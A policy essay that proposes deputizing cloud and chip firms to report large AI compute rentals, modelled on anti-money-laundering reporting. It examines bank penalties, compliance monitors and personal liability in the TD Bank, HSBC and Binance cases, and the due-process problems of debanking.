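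An AI reporting hub should rely mainly on reports triggered by a numerical threshold. Takáts excludes cash reports from his analysis because anybody can check afterwards whether a transaction exceeded $10,000 and whether the bank filed. A state could therefore punish a missed report on a large cluster severely without causing over-reporting. Chip sellers already file some reports of this kind for export control. However, the threshold would need regular revision as chips improved. The $10,000 cash threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been $72,880 in 2023, enough to remove at least 90 percent of cash reports, according to the GAO figures that RegReport cites.

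Firms would have to judge whether unexplained training was worth reporting, and like banks, they would have reason to report too much to avoid penalties for missing something. But few customers rent enough compute to matter, so analysts could read every report and tell the firm whether it was useful. Penalties for honest misjudgments should be modest, and a firm whose reports were consistently worthless could pay a fee, as Takáts suggests.

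Information about refused customers is the most useful to share between countries, since a shell company that a cloud provider in Ireland turns away may try a provider in Malaysia next. Banks already have to report transactions that a customer only attempted, for the same reason. The message could contain only the company's name, its owners if known, how much compute it wanted and why the supplier refused. It should not oblige other suppliers to refuse the customer too, or one firm's mistake could shut an honest customer out everywhere.

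The British consent system is also worth copying. A cloud company that suspected a customer could ask its national unit for consent before starting the job, and go ahead if the unit did not object within a week. The delay would matter little for a training run that lasts months, and the unit might be able to stop a violation before it began. Customers would probably guess why they were waiting, so secrecy would be weaker than in banking.

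An administrative unit, separate from the intelligence services and from the ministry that promotes the AI industry, would suit most countries. Companies would be reluctant to give customer data to an intelligence service, and foreign governments would be reluctant to answer its requests. Administrative units must persuade others to act, a drawback listed in the table that would matter more for AI than for banking, so the unit would need its own power to pause a job.

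### Trade secrets, state secrets and national champions

A report that a company has rented 60,000 chips for four months would show rivals roughly how large its next model will be and when to expect it, whereas a report on a payment reveals little of value to competitors. Companies would fear leaks like the one behind the stories journalists published in 2020, which were based on more than 2,100 SARs that a Treasury official had leaked. Cloud companies that develop AI themselves would also be reporting on their competitors' plans.

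The hub could limit the harm from leaks by storing very little information. EU units have a tool that turns each unit's list of names into a coded filter, so that another unit can check whether a suspect is on the list without seeing it. An AI hub could work the same way, storing only the fact that some unit has information about a company while that unit keeps the file. This would reduce the damage in a case like Colombia's, although a unit that received a file on request could still leak it.

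State secrets are a harder problem, because armed forces and intelligence agencies use large clusters and no government would let a cloud company report them to a foreign government. An agreement could exempt such clusters, but a state could then break the limit by calling its project military. The agreement could instead have each national unit report only the total size of these clusters, but other governments would have to take that figure on trust.

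Financial intelligence sharing works because governments mostly want the same people caught. When Britain asks FinCEN about a fraudster, the United States gains nothing by protecting him. But the most likely serious violator of an AI agreement is a leading national company, perhaps acting with its government's approval. A request about that company would go to an official whose own ministers want it to succeed. The official could reply that the unit held no relevant information, and nobody abroad could tell whether this was true. Egmont's rule on independence would help if a minister wanted to protect a friend, but would do little if the whole government had decided to cheat.

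China and the United States have shared financial intelligence, but with less trust than one might expect between two FATF members. China's FIU signed a bilateral agreement with FinCEN in 2015 but had not joined Egmont when FATF evaluated the country in 2019. For AI, a similar direct exchange, perhaps through the incident channel that the two governments set up in September 2026, may be more realistic than a hub with 180 members. It would work best when neither government is a suspect, such as when a criminal group rents chips through shell companies in both countries.

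Rival states have sometimes agreed to report on themselves. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear missiles, bombers and warheads. Each could check much of what it received with satellites and inspections, and each expected the other to report in return. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States also stopped sending notifications that June. Deputized firms might provide a similar check on AI, since a foundry in Taiwan or a chip designer in California knows how many chips it sold to a foreign company, whatever that company's government says. Sales records would not cover chips that a country makes for itself.

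## Penalties, monitors and personal liability

Firms check customers and file reports partly because the state punishes those that don't. A large American bank that neglects these duties may face simultaneous action by FinCEN, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Justice Department if prosecutors suspect a crime. Their sanctions are listed here roughly from least to most severe, along with the European equivalent of the last one.

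| Sanction | What happens to the firm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory order | It must correct named faults by set dates | TD Bank, 2024 |
| Fine | It pays the state | UBS Financial Services, 2026 |
| Deferred prosecution | Prosecutors file a criminal charge, then drop it if the firm keeps its promises for some years | HSBC, 2012 |
| Guilty plea | It has a criminal conviction, which can cost it contracts and permissions | Binance, 2023 |
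| Growth cap | It may not grow beyond a set size | TD Bank, 2024 |
| Outside monitor | An outsider inspects it for years and reports to the authorities | HSBC, Binance and TD Bank |
| Loss of licence | It must close | Versobank, 2018 |

The order is approximate, because authorities combine sanctions and a growth cap can cost more than a fine. They rarely use the last sanction, withdrawing a licence. Since 1992, US law has required the OCC to hold a hearing on whether to close any national bank convicted of the main money-laundering offences, but no large American bank has lost its charter this way. The European Central Bank withdrew Versobank's licence over laundering failures, but Versobank was a small Estonian bank. Cloud companies generally need no comparable licence, so a government that wanted to use this sanction for AI would first have to create one.

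### What TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion and then the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the Justice Department's account, reproduced in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank's software did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. The software left out domestic automated payments, such as wages and household bills, and most checks. The bank also introduced the payment app Zelle without making sure the software covered it.

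Senior executives at TD enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not rise from year to year even as profits and risks grew. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD spent an order of magnitude less on anti-money-laundering controls than its peers. Its two most senior anti-money-laundering officials listed their ability to work within flat costs as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

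By 2018 the bank had more than 70,000 unreviewed alerts. The next year a senior executive called the shortage of resources "really concerning", and the global head of anti-money laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". Until about the summer of 2019, one employee reviewed all requests to close personal accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whom the bank had already decided to drop received more than $5 billion before it closed their accounts.

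Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. Da Ying Sze, who led one of them, brought bags of cash into branches, and his network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank failed to name him in more than 500 cash reports, according to FinCEN. In 2020 an analyst flagged a supposed clothing company linked to Sze that was handling $8 million to $20 million in cash each quarter during the pandemic. The compliance officer asked only for the report to be sent quarterly instead of monthly.

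### What TD paid

The four authorities announced about $3.76 billion in penalties but credited some payments against others, as ABA Banking Journal explained. The amounts here are in millions of dollars.

| Authority | Announced | Credited | Left to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 1,887 | 123.5 | 1,763 |
| FinCEN | 1,300 | 543 | 757 |
| OCC | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Federal Reserve | 123.5 | 0 | 123.5 |
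| Total | 3,760 | 666.5 | 3,094 |

TD Bank Group (2024) gave the same total, about $3.09 billion. That was roughly sixteen months' profit for the American bank, which earned about $2.3 billion in 2023. For shareholders of the whole Toronto-Dominion group, which earned about US$8 billion that year, it was under five months' profit. The failures lasted almost ten years, and spread over that time the penalty comes to about $310 million a year, or 13 percent of the American bank's 2023 profit.

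TD also spent $507 million in fiscal 2025 on fixing its U.S. anti-money-laundering controls, according to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*. It spent $561 million in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026). The three-year total would be $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion, nearly half as much as the penalties.

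The OCC also capped the assets of TD's two American banks at $434 billion, the amount they held on 30 September 2024. If TD misses its deadlines, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7 percent, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7 percent for each further year of delay (OCC, 2024). TD needs the OCC's consent to open a branch, and its board must justify its spending on remediation before it pays a dividend. A bank can pay a fine and carry on as before, but under the cap it loses business until it fixes the problem.

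The cap was still in force during fiscal 2026, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*, but TD's American earnings rose 5 percent in the last quarter of that year. MarketBeat's *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call* reported the increase, and the bank hopes to open 100 branches by the end of 2028 if regulators agree.

### HSBC and Binance

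In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion after its American bank failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. The payment equaled about five weeks of the group's pre-tax profit. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charge for five years and then dropped it.

Lanny Breuer, who ran the Justice Department's criminal division, said that if HSBC had been prosecuted, it would almost certainly have lost its American licence and the banking system would have been destabilized. In 2016 Republican staff of a House committee reported that senior officials had overruled the department's own money-laundering prosecutors, who wanted to charge the bank. TD's plea, twelve years after the HSBC case, suggests that a large bank can survive a conviction, at least when its regulators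 have agreed in advance how to respond. A government might be as reluctant to prosecute a cloud company that ran its hospitals' computers as the department was to prosecute HSBC.

Binance, the largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. It had never filed a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, which identified more than 100,000 transactions that the exchange should have reported. TD had neglected its compliance program, but Binance had sought American customers while avoiding American rules. It also had to accept monitors and leave the US market completely, which for an exchange comes close to losing a licence.

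### What a monitor does

A monitor is a private firm, usually of lawyers or investigators, that checks whether a punished company is keeping its promises. TD had to propose at least three candidates for FinCEN to choose from. In February 2025 FinCEN and the Justice Department picked Guidepost Solutions, according to Compliance Week's *Regs name TD Bank’s compliance monitor*. TD pays for the monitor out of the $500 million it had set aside for compliance work, Balu reported for Reuters.

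The monitor can ask for documents, interview staff and watch systems at work. It recommends changes, and TD must adopt them or propose another way to achieve the same thing. If they still disagree, FinCEN considers both sides' reasons when deciding whether TD has met its obligations. The monitor should report possible crimes by senior managers directly to FinCEN, not to the bank. It also oversees consultants who are searching TD's transactions since 2018 for activity the bank should have reported. They must finish by April 2027.

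Because the company pays its monitor, the monitor has reason to go easy on it in the hope of more work. FinCEN therefore barred TD from hiring its monitor, Guidepost, for two years after the monitorship ends. The arrangement can also tempt a monitor to do more work than necessary, since the company cannot easily dismiss it.

In December 2026 TD's chief executive said he was confident that management would complete its repairs in 2027, but the monitor, Guidepost, has not yet given its view. The Justice Department set a three-year term for the monitorship and FinCEN set a four-year term, so it should end in early 2029 unless FinCEN shortens or extends it. Before then Guidepost must decide whether it can certify that the bank's controls are reasonably designed and working.

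The public may never read the monitor's findings. The reports go to FinCEN, the Justice Department, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and stay confidential unless FinCEN decides otherwise or the law requires disclosure. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the release of an edited report by HSBC's monitor after a customer asked to see it, but an appeals court reversed the order the next year. Confidentiality helps staff speak frankly and keeps criminals from learning where the gaps are. It would work badly in an international AI agreement, because other governments would want to know whether an American or Chinese cloud company had changed, and they would have to rely on what the company's own government told them.

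A monitor doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined HSBC £63.9 million for weak transaction monitoring between 2010 and 2018, a period that covers all five years of the American agreement.

American policy now discourages the use of monitors. In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told prosecutors to impose one only if the benefits outweighed the cost and burden on the business. Prosecutors now consider whether a regulator already oversees the company, and they cap the monitor's hourly rates and approve its budget. The department also reviewed existing monitorships and ended some early, including those of the commodities trader Glencore. Companies had long complained that monitors ran up bills on matters far from the original offence. But without a monitor, prosecutors have to rely more on what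 the company reports about itself. Unreliable internal reporting was part of the problem at TD, where compliance managers gave the board over-optimistic forecasts for years.

The department went further for crypto in April 2025, when Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges for what their customers did or for unwitting breaches of regulations. This withdrew much of the criminal threat behind deputization in that industry without changing the law or FATF's standards.

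### When neglect pays

A firm that cares only about money will underinvest in compliance when

*s* > *q* × *P*

where *s* is the cost it saves, *q* the chance that the authorities catch it and *P* the penalty if they do. Suppose a bank saves $40 million a year for ten years, or $400 million, and would face a $3 billion penalty. If the chance of being caught is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $300 million and neglect pays. At 20 percent the expected penalty is $600 million and neglect doesn't pay. The two sides balance at about 13 percent. Delay makes neglect more attractive. If the penalty comes only at the end of the ten years and the interest rate is 5 percent, the chance of being caught has to reach about 17 percent.

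The lower limit on the fine in Takáts's model of reporting follows the same logic. Remediation costs and growth caps also count toward *P*, so TD's punishment was heavier than its fine alone.

Some firms also profit from the forbidden customers, so the expected penalty has to outweigh that profit as well as the money saved by not checking. If a chip seller made $300 million on a prohibited sale and had a 10 percent chance of being caught, only a penalty above $3 billion would deter it, even if checking the buyer would have cost nothing. Raising the chance of detection is usually easier than raising the penalty, since a state cannot fine a firm more than the firm can pay.

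The managers who make the decision face a different calculation. Suppose an executive earns an extra $100,000 a year for keeping costs flat, then leaves after four years. Shareholders pay any later fine on the firm, and many of them will have bought their shares after the savings were made. Even if the executive had a 10 percent chance of paying a $250,000 fine personally, the expected cost would be $25,000, against a gain of $400,000.

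### Punishing people as well as firms

In 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, who was chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram until 2008. Swindlers had persuaded victims to send money through MoneyGram outlets, and some outlet owners were in on the fraud. FinCEN alleged that Haider had failed to cut off outlets despite strong signs that they were complicit, and had kept the fraud department's information from the analysts who filed suspicious-activity reports. He eventually paid $250,000.

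Haider argued that the law put the duty to run a compliance program on the company alone. A federal judge in Minnesota rejected this argument in January 2016, and Haider settled in 2017. He accepted responsibility for several failures and agreed to a three-year ban on compliance work for any money-transfer business. The case alarmed compliance officers, who often cannot set their own budgets or overrule the sales staff. If they carry most of the personal risk, capable people may avoid the job, and those who take it may report everything to protect themselves.

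FinCEN blamed TD Bank's American compliance officer for failing to ask for enough money or pass on bad news, but that officer had no direct authority over the head of technology who ran the monitoring software. The board knew that staffing was inadequate and acted too slowly. A penalty on the compliance officer alone would miss the people who enforced the flat budget.

Britain's senior managers regime, which began with banks in March 2016, is meant to reach such people. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and one of them must answer for the firm's defences against financial crime. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they must show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Before the regime started, the government dropped a plan to make managers prove their innocence. Regulators have brought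 few cases. The first fine on a bank chief under the regime, £642,430 against Jes Staley of Barclays in 2018, was for trying to identify a whistleblower and was unrelated to laundering. Supporters of the regime reply that managers behave better when they know exactly what they answer for, an effect that can't be measured by counting fines.

American prosecutors have charged TD branch employees. Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant store manager in New York, pleaded guilty to helping Sze's network in return for more than $11,000 in gift cards, according to Castanet's *Former TD Bank employee pleads guilty to money laundering facilitation*. FinCEN's settlement covers only the bank, so the agency can still act against individuals. The monitor is reviewing which staff to discipline and whose past pay to recover. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that TD and some of its executives must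 face most of the claims in a shareholder lawsuit, according to Price (2026), *TD Bank Must Face Bulk Of Investors' AML Penalties Suit*. The judge thought some of their statements might have played down the bank's problems.

Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, is the most prominent executive to go to prison for failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering program. He resigned, paid a $50 million fine and served a four-month sentence in 2024. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025 but left the company's conviction in place. The White House called the prosecution part of the Biden administration's "war on cryptocurrency", while critics noted that an investor had recently bought a $2 billion stake in Binance using a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company. Trump said he did not know who Zhao was. The pardon lowers the penalty other executives can expect, especially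 those with friends in government, who would include the heads of large AI and cloud companies.

### Do fines change conduct?

An earlier fine did not stop TD from offending again. In 2013 FinCEN and the OCC fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report a Ponzi scheme run by the Florida lawyer Scott Rothstein. The conduct in the criminal case began the next year, and the bank later processed more than $300 million for another Ponzi scheme. FinCEN noted that TD substantially increased its resources only late, and largely after it knew it was under investigation. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10 and 20 percent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the Justice Department before. This figure shows that many companies offend again, but it does not prove that penalties fail, because large companies have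 more chances to offend and more investigators watching them.

Köster and Pelster (2017), in *Financial Penalties and Bank Performance*, studied 671 penalties on 68 listed banks between 2007 and 2014. Penalties were associated with lower profits before tax but not after tax, which the researchers attributed to banks deducting some of the penalties. FinCEN forbade TD to deduct its penalty. The study also found that banks with larger penalties had higher share returns, perhaps because investors were relieved to see cases closed or thought the misconduct had earned more than it cost. The study is only indirect evidence about deterrence because it covered many kinds of misconduct and measured financial performance rather than behaviour.

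The Italian study of bank inspections is more encouraging, since banks reported more after inspections that led to discipline. This fits the deterrence condition, because regular inspection raises the chance of being caught. A modest sanction soon after a failure may therefore improve reporting more than a huge one ten years later.

Critics argue that large fines mainly lead banks to drop customers, since closing a risky account is usually cheaper than checking it more carefully. In 2013, within a year of its settlement, HSBC asked more than 40 diplomatic missions in London to take their business elsewhere. It said it was applying the same commercial tests to all its customers, and nobody can tell how many missions it would have dropped without the settlement. FinCEN tried to discourage such closures in its order against TD, noting that a bank can often limit services or watch an account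 more closely instead.

Regulators may now also punish banks for being too strict. In October 2026, two years after fining TD for weak controls, the OCC named it among nine banks that had "denied, debanked and discriminated against customers and lawful businesses" (Johnson, 2026, *TD, BMO among nine banks named in U.S. banking discrimination report*). The OCC's review concerned customers' political beliefs, so it is not evidence that the 2024 penalties caused TD to close accounts.

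## Account closures and due process

TD Bank and HSBC paid billions for keeping customers they should have dropped, whereas a bank that wrongly drops a customer loses only that customer's fees. A bank may therefore do better to turn away a company like Harrow Plant, even though the company has almost certainly done nothing wrong. Regulators call it de-risking when banks end relationships with whole groups of customers in this way instead of managing the risk of each one.

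Filing a suspicious-activity report adds to the pressure on a bank to close the account. If the bank keeps the account and the customer turns out to be a criminal, prosecutors will have a dated record of the bank's suspicions. American law doesn't require the bank to close the account after a report, and investigators sometimes ask it to leave the account open so they can keep watching the money. But closing it is usually safer for the bank.

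### What a customer can demand from the state but not from a bank

If the US government tries to take Harrow Plant's money through civil forfeiture, a procedure for seizing property linked to crime, the company has rights that it lacks if its bank closes its account.

| | The government tries to forfeit the money | The bank closes the account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | It must notify the owner | The contract usually allows closure at any time |
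| Reasons | It must say what crime it thinks the money is linked to | It generally need not give any |
| Proof | If the owner contests the case, it must show that the link is more likely than not | A suspicion is enough, and so is a commercial preference |
| Hearing | The owner can insist on going to court | The owner can complain to the bank, or sue under a contract that permits the closure |

A bank that closes an account normally returns the balance, whereas in forfeiture the state takes the money. But a company without an account cannot easily pay wages or receive payments from abroad, and other banks may ask why it lost the last one. Experts quoted in Law360's *Trump's Capital One Suit Tests Vast Debanking Powers* called closures based on opaque compliance concerns "devastating" for the companies and law firms affected. Constitutional guarantees of due process generally bind only the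 state, so customers generally cannot invoke them against a bank, even when the state required the checks that led to the closure.

Secrecy makes a mistake hard to correct. Harrow Plant could explain the $180,000 payment with an invoice for two excavators, but only if it knew that this payment was the problem. In September 2026, after banks asked how much they could tell customers, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC issued their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. Under the statement, this secrecy does not extend to the facts behind a report. The bank may tell Harrow Plant that it is closing the account over suspicious activity, and discuss the dates, amounts and parties, even if the company could guess from this that the bank had filed a report.

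The statement permits banks to give these explanations but does not require it. Unauthorized disclosure of a report is a crime, so a cautious bank will still prefer to say nothing. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* says that the OCC reviewed the nine largest national banks and found that their closure notices often explained little, and that confidentiality rules "alone do not account for" this. Explaining a decision also takes staff time and gives the customer grounds to dispute it.

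A British case shows how long it can take to test a bank's suspicion in court. In 2006 and 2007 HSBC's private bank delayed four transfers for Jayesh Shah, a businessman in Zimbabwe, while it reported them and waited for official consent. It would not tell him why. Shah said the delays led the Zimbabwean authorities to suspect him and seize his assets, and he claimed more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that a bank sued over such delays had to prove it had really been suspicious. Shah lost at trial in 2012 because the staff had honestly suspected him, and English law did not require them to have good grounds.

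### Who loses accounts

Money-transfer companies are an obvious group for a bank to drop because they handle many small payments for people the bank never meets, often to countries it considers risky, and pay the bank little. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28 percent of responding companies, and 45 percent of the agents who collect money for them, said they could no longer get banking services. Firms that had lost accounts had more reason to respond, so the true shares were probably lower.

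In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses in Britain that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest carrier of money to Somalia, where families received more than $1 billion a year from relatives abroad. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction that November by arguing that Barclays had abused a dominant position, and the two settled the next year. Dahabshiil had to rely on competition law because no law gave it a right to an account.

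After the account closures, the money mostly kept moving, but by routes that are harder to monitor. In 2018 GAO interviewed 12 American money-transfer companies that served Haiti, Liberia, Nepal or Somalia. All 12 had lost bank accounts in the previous ten years, and nine were moving some funds outside the banking system, for instance by cash courier. Cash doesn't leave the records that let investigators trace a bank transfer long afterwards, so de-risking can weaken the enforcement that caused it.

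Charities have had similar trouble. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns on this issue, published a survey of US nonprofits working abroad. Two-thirds reported some difficulty with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common complaint, at 37 percent, while only 6 percent had had an account closed. Forty-two percent had carried cash when transfers failed. These figures suggest that closures are a small part of the problem for charities, though a transfer that arrives a month late may be no use for earthquake relief.

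Some refusals start with an error in another company's database. HSBC closed the account of the Finsbury Park Mosque in London in 2014, saying only that the mosque now fell outside its "risk appetite". The mosque had once been notorious for the extremist preacher Abu Hamza, but new trustees had taken it over in 2005. It later discovered that World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, had listed it under terrorism. Thomson Reuters, which owned the database, apologized and paid damages in 2017. HSBC never said whether it had relied on the entry.

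Whole countries can lose access to international payments when large banks drop smaller ones. A bank in a small country usually needs a correspondent, a larger bank abroad that holds an account for it and makes its payments in dollars or euros. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), writing for the Bank for International Settlements, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The decline was sharper in countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit finance. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2016 that only two of Belize's nine banks still had full correspondent services.

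Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, studied companies in emerging Europe whose banks lost correspondent banks because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. The companies exported less and made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their total revenue and employment fell. This is better evidence of harm than a count of lost correspondent relationships, because some of those relationships may have been redundant.

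Anti-money-laundering rules are only one reason banks have closed accounts. The US Treasury concluded in its 2023 strategy on de-risking that profitability was the primary factor in banks' decisions. Low interest rates and tighter capital rules after the 2008 crisis also made small accounts less attractive. But the cost of checking customers under anti-money-laundering rules helps make accounts unprofitable, so a bank that closes an account for commercial reasons may still be responding partly to those rules.

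### Operation Choke Point

Account closures became a political issue in the United States when officials pressed banks to drop customers in certain industries. In 2013 the Justice Department began an investigation it called Operation Choke Point and subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment processors. The department was targeting fraudsters who took money from consumers' accounts, and reasoned that they could not operate if banks refused to process their payments.

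The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of high-risk merchants in 2011 that included legal businesses, such as payday lenders and ammunition sellers, alongside Ponzi schemes. Republicans in Congress accused the government of using banks to shut down businesses it disliked but could not ban. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. The next year, its inspector general concluded that the agency's part in Operation Choke Point had been inconsequential, but also described emails in which officials showed personal hostility to payday lending. The Justice Department's ethics office cleared the department's lawyers of misconduct. In August 2017 the department, under the Trump administration, called the operation misguided and confirmed that it was over. The FDIC settled a suit by payday lenders in 2019 without paying damages.

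Some of the payment processors were knowingly serving fraudsters, and it is reasonable to subpoena a bank that ignores large numbers of disputed payments. But a payday lender whose bank dropped it after informal pressure from an examiner had no official decision to appeal. The Supreme Court has since made such pressure easier to challenge. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it held unanimously that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York regulator who had allegedly coerced insurers and banks into cutting ties with it because of its gun-rights advocacy. A customer still has to show that an official applied the pressure, which is difficult when supervisors' conversations with banks are confidential.

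### Nigel Farage and Coutts

In June 2023 Nigel Farage, the British politician who had led the campaign for Brexit, said that his bank was closing his accounts without explanation. The bank was Coutts, a private bank owned by NatWest. The BBC reported that he had fallen below its wealth threshold. Farage then used data-protection law to obtain the bank's internal papers, which showed that its reputational risk committee had discussed his politics at length and judged that his views did not fit the bank's values. NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, resigned after admitting that she had been the BBC's source.

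NatWest hired the law firm Travers Smith to investigate Coutts's decision to close Nigel Farage's accounts. In October 2023 the firm found that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, since Coutts was losing money on the accounts, but that Farage's reputation and views had also counted. It criticized how the bank had treated him. NatWest apologized and settled with Farage in March 2025 on confidential terms. Without the bank's internal papers, the public would have known only the commercial reason.

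British banks closed about 343,000 accounts over financial-crime concerns in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier. After the Farage affair, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 34 firms for data, and none reported closing an account in the year to June 2023 primarily because of a customer's political views. The firms were reporting their own motives, and their answers could leave out cases like Farage's, where political views may have been a secondary reason. Even so, closures over financial-crime concerns evidently far outnumbered political ones.

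### The American order and the OCC's findings

In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on fair banking that directed regulators to look for banks that had engaged in "politicized or unlawful debanking." The order defines this as restricting someone's access to financial services because of political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business that the bank disfavors for political reasons (Legal 500, *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank "Debanking Activities"*, 2026).

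The OCC's early findings, published in December 2025, listed nine sectors that large banks had restricted, including coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco and crypto-assets. According to Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* (2025), the banks mostly cited reputation or environmental commitments, and cited financial crime only for crypto. The law firm also noted that the findings left out regulators' pressure on banks, which the executive order had criticized. Banking Dive reported that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, called the findings a "nothing burger" because they showed extra review rather than refusals, and said the banks' conduct was entirely legal.

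The final report of 14 October 2026 describes banks refusing customers. According to Brown (2026), in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics*, PNC turned down a media company in 2021 after an employee objected that its conservative owners held views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". Capital One declined to serve both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organization. JPMorgan repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and employees later removed references to its politics from internal records. Bank of America tried to win back a private-prison company after Trump returned to office, although the company's reputation had hardly changed.

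Other cases were weaker. TD discussed an anti-immigration group's views when considering it for a pandemic loan, but the group withdrew because it did not qualify. The OCC searched nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents but said it could not measure how common such closures were. It also cautioned that the number of examples from a bank does not show how often the bank did this, and it cited no violation of law, National Law Review reported. The OCC's head is a presidential appointee, and the president was suing two of the nine banks, which is a reason to rely on the documents more than on the agency's claim of "irrefutable evidence".

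JPMorgan said that the report covered "a limited number of historical interactions" and that it had improved its practices, according to Bloomberg's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator*. The bank also agreed with the administration that years of second-guessing by regulators had created a "culture of caution". The Bank Policy Institute welcomed supervisors' shift in focus from reputational to financial risk. Both replies put much of the blame on supervisors, which suits the banks but is also consistent with the incentives described above. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to investigate the banks in the report, and the OCC is considering further rules.

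### Trump's suits against his banks

Two lawsuits depend on whether a bank closed accounts because of politics or risk. The Trump Organization sued Capital One in March 2025 for closing hundreds of its accounts in 2021. A federal judge in Miami dismissed the complaint as "deficient" in March 2026, but let the company gather evidence from the bank for 90 days and refile, according to Mint's *Trump Suit Against Capital One Dismissed But Can Be Refiled*.

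In July the bank asked the judge to dismiss the new complaint permanently. NPR's *Capital One says it closed Trump Organization accounts over money-laundering concerns* (2026) reported the bank's defence that it closed the accounts after a months-long review by its financial-crimes team, not in response to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to Reuters' *Capital One and JPMorgan bet that fighting Trump may be safer than settling* (2026), Capital One has not accused Trump or his businesses of laundering money, and the Trump Organization calls the review a pretext. Trump and his businesses opposed the motion in August, the latest reported step in the case. Law360's *Trump Says Capital One Accounts Case Shouldn't Be Tossed* described their argument.

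Trump sued JPMorgan and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, for $5 billion in January 2026. The bank then acknowledged for the first time that it had closed his accounts. The Independent's *JPMorgan concedes it closed Trump's accounts after Jan. 6 attack* quotes the bank's letter of February 2021, which advised him to "find a more suitable institution". JPMorgan denies any political motive and says it closes accounts that create legal or regulatory risk. *Chase Gets Trump's $5B Fla. Debanking Case Sent To NY* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a Florida judge sent the case to New York on 30 September, agreeing with the bank that Trump's side had improperly named Dimon to keep it in Florida. No court has decided why JPMorgan closed the accounts.

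Political closures happen to customers on the left and the right, but nobody has shown that they are common. In 2025 Reuters searched 8,361 complaints to the consumer bureau about banks closing accounts and found that only 35 contained any of the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". A word search must miss customers who never learned why they were dropped, and JPMorgan's altered records show that a bank's files can be unreliable too. Still, the figures for money-transfer firms, small banks and British account holders suggest that cost and fear of penalties account for far more closures. Few of those customers are famous enough for their cases to reach a court or a newspaper.

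### What remedies would cost

**Notice and reasons.** Since 28 April 2026, British payment providers have had to give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a specific explanation before closing an account. The rule covers only contracts made from that date, so most existing accounts remain outside it. Notice also gives criminals more time to use their accounts, as TD Bank's slow closures did. The British rules therefore contain exceptions for suspected serious crime and for explanations that would break the law. These exceptions limit the harm to enforcement, but they also remove the protections from honest customers whom the bank wrongly suspects. Customers who get neither notice nor reasons may also guess that the bank has reported them.

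**A right to a basic account.** Every consumer legally resident in the European Union has a right to an account for everyday payments, unless opening it would break the rules against money laundering. France also lets its central bank assign a bank to a person or business that has been refused an account. Such an account does little to weaken enforcement if the bank limits it to wages and bills, because large sums would stand out. It would be of little use to a company like Dahabshiil, whose business is the payments that worry banks. A broader right would force banks to keep customers they consider dangerous, and supervisors would have to punish a bank less when such a customer turned out to be a criminal.

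An American rule that took effect in June 2026 forbids the OCC and the FDIC to criticize a bank over "reputation risk", meaning bad publicity unrelated to its finances or operations. It also forbids them to press banks to close accounts because of customers' views. The regulator of credit unions has adopted a similar ban. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026) notes that the rule does not require banks to do or avoid any business. It would therefore have helped the payday lenders of 2013 more than Farage. The rule does little to weaken enforcement, because examiners can still act on evidence of laundering.

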